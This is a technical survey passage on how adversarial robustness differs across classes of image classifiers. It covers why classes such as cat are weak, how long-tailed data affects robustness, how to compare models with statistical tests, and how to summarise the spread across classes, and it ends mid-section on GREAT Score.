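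Tian and colleagues created a new similarity between classes by giving the digits in MNIST coloured backgrounds, some of which different digits shared. A 2 had the same background as a 3, for instance, but not as a 5. With normal training, the network was almost as accurate as before. After adversarial training with a large budget of 0.5, the network under attack confused exactly those digits that shared a background. A background colour that a person would ignore could thus determine which digits an attacker can interchange.

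Backgrounds matter for cats too. Tian and colleagues noticed that the cat photographs most resistant to attack had plain white backgrounds, so they replaced the background of all 1,000 cat test images with white, without retraining the network:

| Cat test images | Correct before the attack | Correct under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original background | 710 | 262 | 63% |
| White background | 742 | 403 | 46% |

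Clean accuracy rose by only 3.2 points, but the ASR fell by 17 points. Much of the cat class's vulnerability therefore comes from the rest of the image, not the cat itself. Tian and colleagues suspect that the network has learned accidental links between animals and their surroundings.

### Features that classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) helps explain how similarity between classes could affect training. It examines features that several classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. A wheel helps a classifier tell an automobile from a frog or a ship, but it also raises the score for truck, which makes it easier for an attacker to change the prediction from automobile to truck.

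To measure how much a network relies on such features, Wei and colleagues multiplied each internal feature's value by its weight in the true class's score, then averaged the results over the images of each class to get one list of numbers per class. If the lists for automobile and truck are similar, the network uses many of the same features to recognise both. The researchers compared every pair of classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones, and added up the positive values.

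For a CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially at 8/255, the total was 16.7 after ten epochs and 25.6 when robust accuracy on test images peaked at 47.8%. By the end of training, the total had dropped to 9.0 and robust accuracy to 42.5%. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the training labels, which assign an automobile image a score for automobile and none for truck. Late in training, a network can lower its loss further only by giving up shared features and memorising details of individual training images. Normally trained networks had much lower totals throughout training.

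Adversarially trained networks are most robust when they rely heavily on features that similar classes share. This fits the finding that most successful attacks move an image to a similar class. But Wei and colleagues did not show that shared features cause the gaps in robustness between classes. They set out to explain why robust accuracy falls late in training, and did not measure robustness class by class. A direct test would check whether the classes that share the most features also have the highest ASR, though the results for automobile and truck suggest that the relation would not be simple.

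### Unequal numbers of training images

Adversarial training can leave a class poorly protected because the class is rare in the training data. Many datasets collected in practice are long-tailed, with a few common classes and many rare ones. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in every class, so its differences in robustness between classes must have other causes.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, give a formula for how far the average that training minimises departs from one that counts every class equally. With $C$ classes, of which class 1 is the most common, the difference is

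$$R_{\text{equal}} - R_{\text{train}} = \sum_{i=2}^{C}\left(\frac{1}{C} - p_i\right)(R_i - R_1)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the training data and $R_i$ its robust error. Suppose one class makes up 90% of the data and has a robust error of 30%, while the other makes up 10% and has a robust error of 70%. Training sees an average of 34%, but the average with equal weights is 50%. The difference of 16 points is (0.5 − 0.1) × (70 − 30).

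Normal training has the same bias, but adversarial training can make it worse. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, studied linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes of equal width. When the classes are equally common, the robust classifier usually loses clean accuracy, but it loses the same amount in both classes. When one class is rarer, the gap in clean accuracy between the classes is always wider for the robust classifier than for the normal one.

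One of their examples has 52 features with a standard deviation of 1. Four are strong, with means of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 48 are weak, with means of +0.5 and −0.5. One class is about 7.4 times as common as the other. The budget is 0.75, enough to reverse the average value of a weak feature but not of a strong one. Hu and colleagues give only the clean errors. Attacking the same two classifiers gives the robust errors and attack success rates:

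| | Normal classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Common class, clean error | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Common class, robust error | 84% | 0.6% |
| Rare class, clean error | below 0.1% | 50% |
| Rare class, robust error | 93% | 93% |
| Rare class, ASR | 93% | 87% |

All the added protection goes to the common class. The robust classifier ignores the weak features, and the attack removes three-quarters of the average signal in the strong ones, so the classifier relies heavily on how common each class is. The rare class's attack success rate falls by 6 points, but only because the classifier now misclassifies half of that class without an attack.

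Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, studied a case in which the rare class actually becomes less robust. All $n$ features have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, so the classifier has no weak features to discard. If the common class is $r$ times as common, the robust errors of the rare class under the normal and the robust classifier are

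$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\varepsilon) + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,\eta}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\varepsilon) + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}(\eta-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

The second is always larger because $\eta - \varepsilon$ is smaller than $\eta$. With two features, a mean of 1, a budget of 0.5 and a ratio of 5, robust error rises from 45% to 67%, and the ASR rises from 31% to 45%.

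Cho and colleagues then tested neural networks on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. As the formula predicts, a normally trained network had higher robust accuracy on the rare classes than an adversarially trained one at a small budget of 2/255. Xu and colleagues did not see this on the balanced dataset.

A network trained with PGD at 8/255 on a version of the dataset with an imbalance ratio of 50 had an accuracy over all classes of 52.7% on clean images and 29.3% under attack, an ASR of about 44%. On the rare classes, its accuracy fell from 12.7% to 1.0%, an ASR of about 92%, so the attack undid almost all of the few correct predictions the network made on those classes.

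The theory does not hold for every kind of data. Hu and colleagues showed that when extreme values are common in the data, adversarial training may leave the gap in clean accuracy unchanged or even narrow it. In their experiments on MNIST, adversarial training widened the gap more as the class imbalance grew. On CIFAR-10, the extra gap nearly disappeared at imbalance ratios of 5 and 10, because the normally trained classifier already got almost every image of the rare class wrong and its accuracy on that class could not fall much further.

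Similarity and rarity can also combine. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that classifiers under attack tend to mistake weak classes for particular similar ones, often a rare class for a common one.

### Whether training creates the gaps or reveals them

Benz and colleagues concluded that accuracy gaps between classes come from the data, because very different models did poorly on the same classes. For each model, they listed how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average, then compared the lists by cosine similarity. The similarity between network designs was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and 0.88 on ImageNet, but only 0.64 on MNIST. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made even less difference, with similarities above 0.97.

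These figures describe the clean accuracy of normally trained networks, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks. Five adversarially trained ImageNet networks had similarities above 0.92, but that comparison also concerned accuracy, not attack success. More directly, Tian and colleagues tested four adversarial training methods against five attacks, and in all 20 combinations cat had the lowest robust accuracy and automobile the highest. Later work mostly confirms this. *GF-Score* found that cat was the weakest class in 13 of 17 robust CIFAR-10 models and dog was the weakest in the other four.

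This agreement makes it unlikely that the network design or the optimiser determines which classes are weak. It does not show whether the data or the training objective is responsible, because all these models minimised an average loss on the same images. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the gaps. It would be 1 even if every class's deviation from the model's average were five times as large in one model as in another.

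The size does change with training. Tian and colleagues report that the gap between the best and worst CIFAR-10 class was about five times as large after adversarial training as after standard training. Amerehi and Healy confirmed in 2025 that the spread also grows on ImageNet, though much less. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 adversarially and compared the error rates of its 1,000 classes with those of the standard network:

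| | Average error | Standard deviation across classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, clean images | 20.9% | 15.7 points |
| Adversarially trained, clean images | 32.2% | 17.8 points |
| Standard network, under PGD | 94.1% | 4.7 points |
| Adversarially trained, under PGD | 70.3% | 15.8 points |

Part of the threefold increase in inequality in the last two rows may reflect a difference between classes that the standard network already had but that a strong attack hides. Under attack, the standard network fails on 94% of images, which leaves its classes little room to differ. The clean errors do not have this problem, and their spread grew by only about 2 points.

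Even the order of the classes from weakest to most robust depends partly on how the images are altered. Benz and colleagues found that cat was the weakest class under adversarial attack, but dog was weakest under most ordinary image defects, such as frost or pixelation. With random noise, their network labelled many images of other classes as frogs, which made the frog class look exceptionally robust.

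The best evidence that training affects the gaps between classes comes from changing the training while keeping the data fixed. The TRADES loss penalizes predictions that change under attack, and Tian and colleagues reduced the weight of this penalty from 6 to 0.5 for dog images only. Robust accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs and rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats, shrinking the gap from 17 points to half a point. The resemblance between cats and dogs creates a conflict between the two classes, and the training objective largely determines which class loses robust accuracy.

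## Comparing two models class by class

A developer who retrains a classifier may want to know whether any class has become easier to attack. Comparing each class's attack success rate (ASR) before and after retraining is not enough to tell. A class's ASR may rise because the attack happened to work better on the new model, or because the class has so few test images that its ASR is mostly noise. Both problems are worse for a single class than for an average over all classes.

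### Setting up the comparison

The comparison should use the same test images, norm and budget for both models, and the same attack with the same number of steps and restarts. Small mismatches are easy to overlook. Croce and Hein, for example, list models tested at a budget of 0.031 separately from those tested at 8/255, which is about 0.0314.

To compare two models under the same PGD attack, the tester has to generate new perturbed images for each one, because PGD follows the gradients of the model under test. Perturbations built on one model often fail on another. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) reports attacks on six models that compare two aerial or satellite images of the same place and label the land cover wherever it has changed. Attack success averaged 88% when the perturbations were built on the model being attacked,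 but 4% when they were built on a different model. A developer who attacked the old classifier and then fed the same images to the new one could mistake this failure to transfer for an improvement.

Perturbations made against one model can be reused on others to simulate an attacker who cannot see inside the model under attack. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) does this by building adversarial network traffic against one neural network and testing other intrusion detectors on it. The results don't show how the detectors would rank against an intruder who can see inside them.

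For each class, the tester should report three counts: the test images, those the model classifies correctly before the attack, and those it still classifies correctly under attack. All the usual rates follow from these. Here is an invented example for one class:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct before the attack | 700 | 750 |
| Correct under attack | 400 | 423 |
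| Clean accuracy | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 40.0% | 42.3% |
| ASR | 300/700 = 42.9% | 327/750 = 43.6% |

Readers can also use the counts to convert between denominators, which helps them compare results with those of researchers who, like Alatawi, divide by all adversarial samples.

The tester should also save both models' predictions for every image, with and without the attack. The predictions take up little space, and they are needed to check later whether the two models fail on the same images.

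### When the attack misses more in some classes

Because an attack can miss adversarial examples, it gives only a lower bound on a class's ASR. (Certified scores give a guarantee from the other side.) Let $s_k$ be the shortfall for class $k$, the true ASR minus the measured one. The measured difference between two models is then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}{}^B_k - \widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}{}^A_k = \left(\mathrm{ASR}^B_k - \mathrm{ASR}^A_k\right) - \left(s^B_k - s^A_k\right)$$

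A weak attack gives the right difference between two models' success rates on a class only if it falls short by the same amount on both models. In practice, the shortfall varies with both the model and the class.

When Tian and colleagues switched from FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, to PGD, the robust accuracy of their network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method fell by 16.2 points for cats but only 9.6 for automobiles. On their TRADES network, it fell by 12.5 points for cats and 5.3 for automobiles. They suggest that many images in the weak classes lie near a decision boundary, so a better search can find perturbations that push them across it.

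A weak attack can even reverse the order of two models on a single class. When Tian and colleagues reused perturbations built on a normally trained network, the network trained with hypersphere embedding (HE) classified 60.8% of cats correctly, compared with 68.3% for the network trained with Mądry's method. Under PGD, the HE network did better on cats, with 34.5% to the other's 25.3%. The HE network had the higher average accuracy under both attacks.

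Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, had reported that adding HE to several kinds of adversarial training consistently improved robustness. Tian and colleagues' PGD results seemed to agree, with HE ahead of all three other defences on average. But HE's outputs make ordinary PGD inefficient, as the gradient of its loss shows. With $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ for its probability and $y$ for the true class, the gradient of cross-entropy is

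$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Each step therefore pushes the true class's logit down and each wrong class's logit up, in proportion to that wrong class's probability. If several wrong classes have similar probabilities, the attack pushes towards all of them at once and may not raise any of them above the true class. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng et al., 2024) describes the same weakness.

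Tian and colleagues' modified attack, Temperature-PGD, divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before computing the probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_c e^{z_c/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 magnifies the differences between logits. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model's predictions do not change, but the attack concentrates on the closest rival. Suppose a classifier with four classes gives a cat image logits of 1.0 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.6 each for frog and deer:

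| | Ordinary PGD | 1/T = 5 | 1/T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cat | 32% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| Share of the upward push on dog | 38% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Share on frog and deer together | 62% | 42% | under 0.1% |

At 1/T = 50, the gradient is tiny because the probability of cat is nearly 1. This doesn't weaken PGD unless the computer rounds the gradient to zero, because PGD uses only the sign of each entry.

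Tian and colleagues tried four settings of 1/T, namely 2, 5, 10 and 50. The table shows HE's robust accuracy under ordinary PGD and two of these settings. The last column gives the network trained with Mądry's method at 1/T = 2, its most damaging setting:

| Class | HE, PGD | HE, 1/T = 5 | HE, 1/T = 50 | Mądry, 1/T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 64.9% | 62.4% | 58.2% | 63.4% |
| Automobile | 79.3% | 74.8% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
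| Bird | 41.0% | 38.4% | 33.3% | 38.8% |
| Cat | 34.5% | 29.4% | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| Deer | 47.9% | 43.1% | 23.0% | 33.9% |
| Dog | 51.5% | 47.8% | 41.6% | 38.5% |
| Frog | 67.6% | 62.9% | 56.2% | 56.6% |
| Horse | 70.5% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% |
| Ship | 76.9% | 74.5% | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| Truck | 73.2% | 70.8% | 65.7% | 66.9% |
| Average | 60.7% | 57.3% | 50.4% | 51.8% |

At 1/T = 50, HE's accuracy fell by 24.9 points on deer and 16.9 on cat, together about 40% of its total loss across classes, but by only 3.6 on horse. HE led Mądry's method on deer by 11.2 points under ordinary PGD but trailed it by 10.9 under the stronger attack, so the difference measured with ordinary PGD was off by 22 points.

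The weak classes suffer most of the damage because the networks' predictions are least confident there. Tian and colleagues measured how evenly each defence spreads its probabilities over the ten classes and found the flattest outputs for deer and cat. HE's outputs were flatter overall than those of the other defences. The outputs of the network trained with Mądry's method are less flat, so ordinary PGD was already close to the best result achievable by adjusting the temperature.

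These results come from one retrained network, so they do not show that HE never helps. Temperature-PGD is also not stronger than PGD on every class. For Mądry's method, robust accuracy on automobiles was 71.6% under PGD and 72.0% under Temperature-PGD. A tester can account for this by counting an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it, as AutoAttack does with its own set of attacks.

### AutoAttack and checks by class

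The right temperature depends on the model, and sometimes the logits have to be shrunk rather than magnified. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence whose logits were so large that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any predictions. The defence classified 79.67% of images correctly under AutoAttack's cross-entropy component and 40.22% under the full ensemble.

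AutoAttack removes the need to choose a temperature because one of its losses, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), does not depend on the scale of the logits. As long as the model still classifies the image correctly, this loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{a - b}{a - c}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the three highest logits in descending order. For the cat image above, it is −(1.0 − 0.8)/(1.0 − 0.6) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 5 gives −(5 − 4)/(5 − 3), which is still −0.5.

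AutoAttack also avoids splitting its effort among several wrong classes by running a targeted version of this attack against nine of them, one at a time. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class, so it tries to turn a cat into a dog, then a frog, then a deer and so on. The targeted version can be much stronger. Against one published defence, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 48.41% with the untargeted version and 35.93% with the targeted one. On CIFAR-100, the attack targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image and leaves the other 90 untried.

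Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, but Xie and colleagues note that it often takes longer to run than the model took to train. They propose a faster single attack that maximises $p_{\max} - p_y$, the probability of the leading wrong class minus that of the true class. Its gradient combines a direction that lowers the true class's probability with one that raises the leading wrong class's. In their tests on highly ranked RobustBench models, it outperformed existing single attacks, so it is a sensible addition when the full AutoAttack ensemble is too slow.

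Testers can look for uneven shortfalls by comparing attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) applies this check to the defence GAIR-AT, which held up well under PGD and AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack but did much worse under AutoAttack's other three attacks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that a truly robust model should not lose much accuracy when the attack becomes stronger. It also gives a simpler warning sign, which is that PGD fails on some images even with no limit on the perturbation, when it should succeed on all of them. This happened with one published defence.

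Both papers apply their checks to the whole test set, but the same checks work for single classes. An average drop of 10 points for HE would look moderately worrying, but a class-level check that found a drop of 25 points for deer would also show where the first attack had failed. *WAT* (2023), which proposes a training method for weak classes, charts every class under both a 100-step PGD attack and AutoAttack. Its method beats TRADES on two of the weaker classes under both attacks. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) compares the variance between classes under three attacks, and the same method has the lowest variance each time. This agreement makes it less likely that a class-level result depends on a flaw in one attack.

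### Sampling error in a single class

In Tian and colleagues' tests, the network trained with Mądry's method classified 391 of 1,000 bird photographs correctly under PGD, and the TRADES network classified 378 correctly. The TRADES network got 13 fewer right on these photographs, but whether it would also get fewer right on another 1,000 photographs of birds is a statistical question.

If the two rates come from separate samples of images, the 95% margin of error for their difference is approximately

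$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

Here $p$ is a model's rate and $n$ is the number of images in that rate's denominator. Robust accuracy is computed over every test image of the class, while the ASR is computed over only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the ASR's margin is widest in poorly recognised classes.

Comparing ten classes gives ten chances of a false alarm. If two models were equally good in every class and the ten results were independent, at least one difference would pass the 95% test with a probability of 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, tests each comparison at the 99.5% level, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81. Holm's method gives the same protection and is slightly less strict. It divides the 5% error rate by ten for the clearest difference, by nine for the next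 and so on, stopping at the first difference that fails.

For rates near 40%, the margins are:

| Images behind each rate | One class | Corrected for ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 6.2 points |
| 652 | 5.3 points | 7.6 points |
| 100 | 13.6 points | 19.4 points |
| 50 | 19.2 points | 27.5 points |

The second row is the number of cats that Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained model recognised. The third row is the size of a CIFAR-100 class. Tests on large datasets can have even fewer images per class, because testers often save time by attacking only a sample. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for ImageNet, which is enough to estimate an average but provides only about one image for each of its 1,000 classes.

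By this standard, most of the class declines between Tian and colleagues' four defences are too small to generalise from. Robust accuracy under PGD fell in eight cases across the steps from Mądry's method to TRADES, TRADES to MART and MART to HE. The largest decline, for birds between MART and HE, was 4.1 points, with a margin of error of 4.3 even before any correction. The interval runs from a loss of 8.4 points to a gain of 0.2, so a serious decline remains quite possible.

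The decline for deer from TRADES to MART is clear under the stronger attack, Temperature-PGD. The loss of 8.1 points is 3.9 standard errors and would remain significant after correction for all 60 possible comparisons across four defences and ten classes. Under ordinary PGD the loss is 2.9 points, well within the margin of error, so the choice of attack mattered more here than the number of images.

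### Pairing the results image by image

The margins above are calculated as if the two rates came from different images. When both models are tested on the same images, a paired test is more sensitive. It uses only the images where the attack succeeds against one model but not the other, because the many images that are easy or hard for both don't help determine which model is better.

Suppose model A classifies 400 of 1,000 images correctly under attack and model B 375:

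| | B correct under attack | B wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A correct under attack | 360 | 40 |
| A wrong under attack | 15 | 585 |

Moving from A to B, 40 images newly fail and 15 newly hold. If the models were equally robust on this class, each of these 55 images would be as likely to go one way as the other. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from even:

$$z = \frac{40 - 15}{\sqrt{40 + 15}} \approx 3.4$$

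The estimated decline is 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 3.9. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, and its test statistic exceeds the 2.81 needed when testing ten classes. An unpaired comparison would not have detected the decline, because it is well below the 4.3 points such a comparison requires.

The two accuracies alone do not determine the result of a paired test. If 200 images had newly failed and 175 had newly held, the accuracies would still be 40% and 37.5%, but $z$ would be only 1.3. The tester therefore needs to save the result for each image.

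We can still use the published accuracies to work out what a paired test would require. The number of birds classified correctly under PGD fell by 41 from MART to HE. That difference would be significant in the ordinary 95% test if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 437 of the 1,000 birds, and in the ten-class test if they disagreed on fewer than about 213. Two networks with these accuracies and unrelated errors would disagree on about 490. Networks trained on the same data should disagree less often than that, so the difference may well be significant in the ordinary test. Whether it is also significant in the ten-class test depends on results that Tian and colleagues did not publish.

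### When the models recognise different images

Pairing is simple for robust accuracy because every test image of the class counts for both models. For the ASR, each model has its own denominator. The two models in the invented example at the start of this section recognised 700 and 750 images. Suppose 650 of these were the same images:

| Images recognised before the attack by | Number | Broken in A | Broken in B |
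|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 650 | 260 (40%) | 247 (38%) |
| Only A | 50 | 40 (80%) | – |
| Only B | 100 | – | 80 (80%) |
| Total ASR | | 300/700 = 42.9% | 327/750 = 43.6% |

Model B has the higher ASR, even though it also has the higher robust accuracy and is slightly more stable on the 650 images that both models classify correctly. Its ASR is higher because it correctly classifies more of the difficult images, and the attack succeeds on most of those. A developer who looked only at the ASR would count these additional correct classifications as a loss of stability.

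To compare stability on the same images, the tester can restrict McNemar's test to the 650 that both models recognised. If 12 of these fail only under B and 25 fail only under A, $z$ is 13/√37, or about 2.1 in B's favour. That is significant for a single class, but not after correcting for ten. The shared images are probably easier than the rest, so the tester should also report how many images only one model recognised and how often attacks on them succeeded.

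A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between the two models' full ASRs. The tester draws 1,000 images at random from the class's 1,000, with repeats allowed, and keeps each image's results under both models together. The tester then recalculates both ASRs and subtracts one from the other. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The number of images each model recognises can vary between draws, so the interval accounts for uncertainty in both denominators.

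### Why the lowest score is usually too low

Many papers compare models by their weakest class. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to come from a weak class whose score was also lowered by chance, so it underestimates how well the model really does on its weakest class.

The bias is easiest to see when all classes are equally robust. Suppose a model has a true robust accuracy of 40% in each of ten classes, and the tester has 1,000 images per class. Chance will make the scores vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. On average, the lowest of the ten will be about 37.6% and the highest 42.4%, a gap of nearly 5 points due entirely to chance. With 100 images per class, the average lowest score is about 32.5%. With 100 classes of 100 images each, as in CIFAR-100, it drops to about 28%.

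Retraining can appear to repair a weak class when it has not. If a tester picks the class with the lowest score under model A and then measures that class on new images, its score will tend to rise, by about 2.4 points in the ten-class example, even if the model has not changed. A developer can avoid this effect by choosing the weakest class with one set of images and comparing the models on another.

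The bias also works against models with equal accuracy across classes. The model with 40% accuracy in every class scores about 37.6% on its apparent weakest class. A model with a true accuracy of 38% in one class and much higher accuracy in the rest scores close to 38%, because chance rarely changes which class comes last. The second model therefore tends to look slightly better on its weakest class, although its true accuracy there is 2 points lower.

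This bias is usually small on CIFAR-10 because cat often trails the other classes clearly. When two classes are close, as cat (26.3%) and deer (27.5%) were for MART under Temperature-PGD, the bias is at most about 0.8 points. It matters most for datasets with many classes and few images per class.

### Checkpoints and training runs

Testing on more images reduces sampling error, but it does not show whether a class's result depends on when training stopped. In *CFA*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a model after each epoch of one adversarial training run on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 101 and 120, average robust accuracy usually changed by less than 1 point from one epoch to the next, while the lowest class accuracy often changed by nearly 10 points.

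| Checkpoint | Average robust accuracy | Lowest class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 108 | 53.2% | 23.5% |
| Epoch 110 | 52.6% | 28.1% |

Researchers commonly keep the checkpoint with the best average, which here is epoch 108. Two epochs later, the average was 0.6 points lower but the weakest class was 4.6 points higher. With 1,000 images per class, changes of nearly 10 points are too large to be sampling error, so the model's performance on its weak classes was changing. Wei and colleagues report only the lowest figure, so the weakest class may also have changed.

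Comparing one checkpoint from each of two training methods could therefore show a 5-point difference that would disappear if either run had stopped slightly earlier. For another experiment, Wei and colleagues averaged each class's robust accuracy over 20 epochs, which smooths out much of this variation. A developer who needs to deploy a single checkpoint should fix the rule for choosing it in advance and apply that rule to validation images. Picking the checkpoint whose weakest class scores highest on the test set would make that class look better than it is.

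Results also vary between training runs, because each run starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different order. Durgule trained with three random seeds and tested robustness by running PGD from three starting points and keeping the worst result for each image. The extra starting points make the attack stronger, but only the extra seeds show how much the outcome depends on the training run.

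The number of training runs a comparison needs depends on the claim. To choose between two finished models, a tester needs only one copy of each and can use the paired test. To show that one training method protects cats better than another, the tester needs several runs of both. Suppose the robust accuracy for cats varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With five runs of each method, the 95% margin for the difference between their averages is about 4.4 points. With three runs of each, it is about 6.8 points, however many cat images the tester uses.

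### Rare and poorly recognised classes

The remote-sensing results of Yu and colleagues show how badly a class-level ASR can mislead when the model barely recognises the class. They define the ASR as the relative fall in the F-score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are right. On one of their four datasets, bridges appear in only 0.45% of the land-cover changes. With an attack at a budget of 2/255, the six models had these results for bridges:

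| Model | F-score before the attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FoBa | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| BGSNet | 15.89% | 2.43% |
| CPGNet | 15.99% | 5.35% |
| EGMSNet | 74.14% | 7.42% |
| ChangeMamba | 5.81% | 16.49% |

HRSCD4 and FoBa almost never identify a bridge correctly, so the attack has almost no correct predictions to change, and their ASR makes them look perfectly stable. EGMSNet, the only model that recognises bridges well, ranks fifth of six for stability by this measure. HRSCD4's rate is zero only because the formula adds a small constant to the denominator. Without the constant, the rate would be 0/0, and a tester should mark it as undefined.

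This can also happen with classes that are not rare. On another dataset, trees appear in about 8% of the changes, yet HRSCD4 again has an F-score and an ASR of zero for that class. Yu and colleagues conclude that a high class-level ASR is informative only if the class has enough examples and a meaningful score before the attack, and that without these a low ASR does not establish robustness. They recommend that future studies use repeated trials, uncertainty estimates and absolute error counts.

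The usual formula for the margin of error is also unreliable with very few examples. If a model correctly classifies 10 images of a class and the attack succeeds on none of them, the formula gives a margin of zero, while an exact binomial calculation gives a 95% interval from 0% to about 31%.

When a classifier labels each pixel, the test set contains far more pixels than independent examples. A single bridge may cover thousands of pixels, and one perturbation can change most of their labels together. Testers should therefore estimate uncertainty by resampling whole images or scenes. If all the bridges come from three scenes, even a million bridge pixels provide little evidence of how the model would treat bridges in a fourth.

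## Summarising the spread across classes

Comparing two models class by class produces 20 numbers on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on ImageNet. Researchers often condense each model's class scores into one number that measures how unequal they are. They use several such measures, which can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Four measures on one set of scores

Suppose a model with four classes has robust accuracies of 20%, 50%, 60% and 70%, for an average of 50%. Four common summaries of these scores are:

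- The weakest-class score is the lowest of them, 20%.
- The range is the highest score minus the lowest, 50 points.
- The class-wise variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The distances are −30, 0, 10 and 20, so the variance is (900 + 0 + 100 + 400)/4 = 350.
- The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is half the average difference between two classes, divided by the mean.

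With $K$ classes, scores $m_k$ and mean $\bar m$, the Gini coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |m_i - m_j|}{2K^2\,\bar m}$$

The six pairs of classes differ by 160 points in total, and the formula counts each pair twice, so $G$ is 320/(2 × 16 × 50) = 0.20. A value of 0 means all classes have the same score.

Three other sets of scores show how the measures differ:

| Class scores (%) | Mean | Weakest | Range | Variance | Gini |
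|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 350 | 0.20 |
| 20, 20, 70, 70 | 45 | 20 | 50 | 625 | 0.28 |
| 10, 25, 30, 35 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 87.5 | 0.20 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, one class has dropped from 50% to 20%, but neither the weakest-class score nor the range has changed. In the third row, every score is half its value in the first, which halves the range, reduces the variance to a quarter and leaves the Gini coefficient the same. A tester who looked only at the range would conclude that the third model is fairer than the first, although every class is worse off.

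Zhao and colleagues use the normalised standard deviation, which is the standard deviation across classes divided by the mean. Like the Gini coefficient, it measures relative spread. Under FGSM, their normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an average robust accuracy of 18.6% and a normalised standard deviation of 0.436. For their PGD-trained network, the figures were 56.7% and 0.283. Multiplying each network's two figures gives standard deviations of about 8 and 16 points, so the normally trained network's accuracy varies less across classes in absolute terms but more relative to its mean.

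The Gini coefficient also depends on whether the tester applies it to successes or failures. The robust errors in the third row (90%, 75%, 70% and 65%) have a Gini coefficient of 0.07, down from 0.20 for the errors in the first row. The range and variance are the same for errors as for accuracies. A tester who reports a Gini coefficient for attack success rates (ASRs) should therefore state whether it describes $\mathrm{ASR}_k$ or $1 - \mathrm{ASR}_k$.

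Tian and colleagues published the range and variance for each of their four defences. Adding the Gini coefficient, calculated from their class scores under PGD, gives:

| Defence | Average | Weakest class | Range | Variance | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 52.1% | 25.3% | 46.3 | 224.3 | 0.159 |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 29.4% | 51.2 | 263.6 | 0.161 |
| MART | 58.2% | 35.4% | 42.6 | 235.1 | 0.146 |
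| HE | 60.7% | 34.5% | 44.8 | 224.8 | 0.138 |

MART has the best score on its weakest class and the smallest range, HE has the lowest Gini coefficient, and Mądry's method has the lowest variance by a small margin. A paper that reported only the variance could present Mądry's method as the fairest of the four, even though its weakest class scores 4 to 10 points lower than the weakest classes of the other three.

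### GREAT Score and its split by class

*GF-Score* summarises the spread across classes without attacking the model. It builds on a method by Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, which scores an image by how strongly the model prefers the true class:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\left\{f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),\; 0\right\}$$

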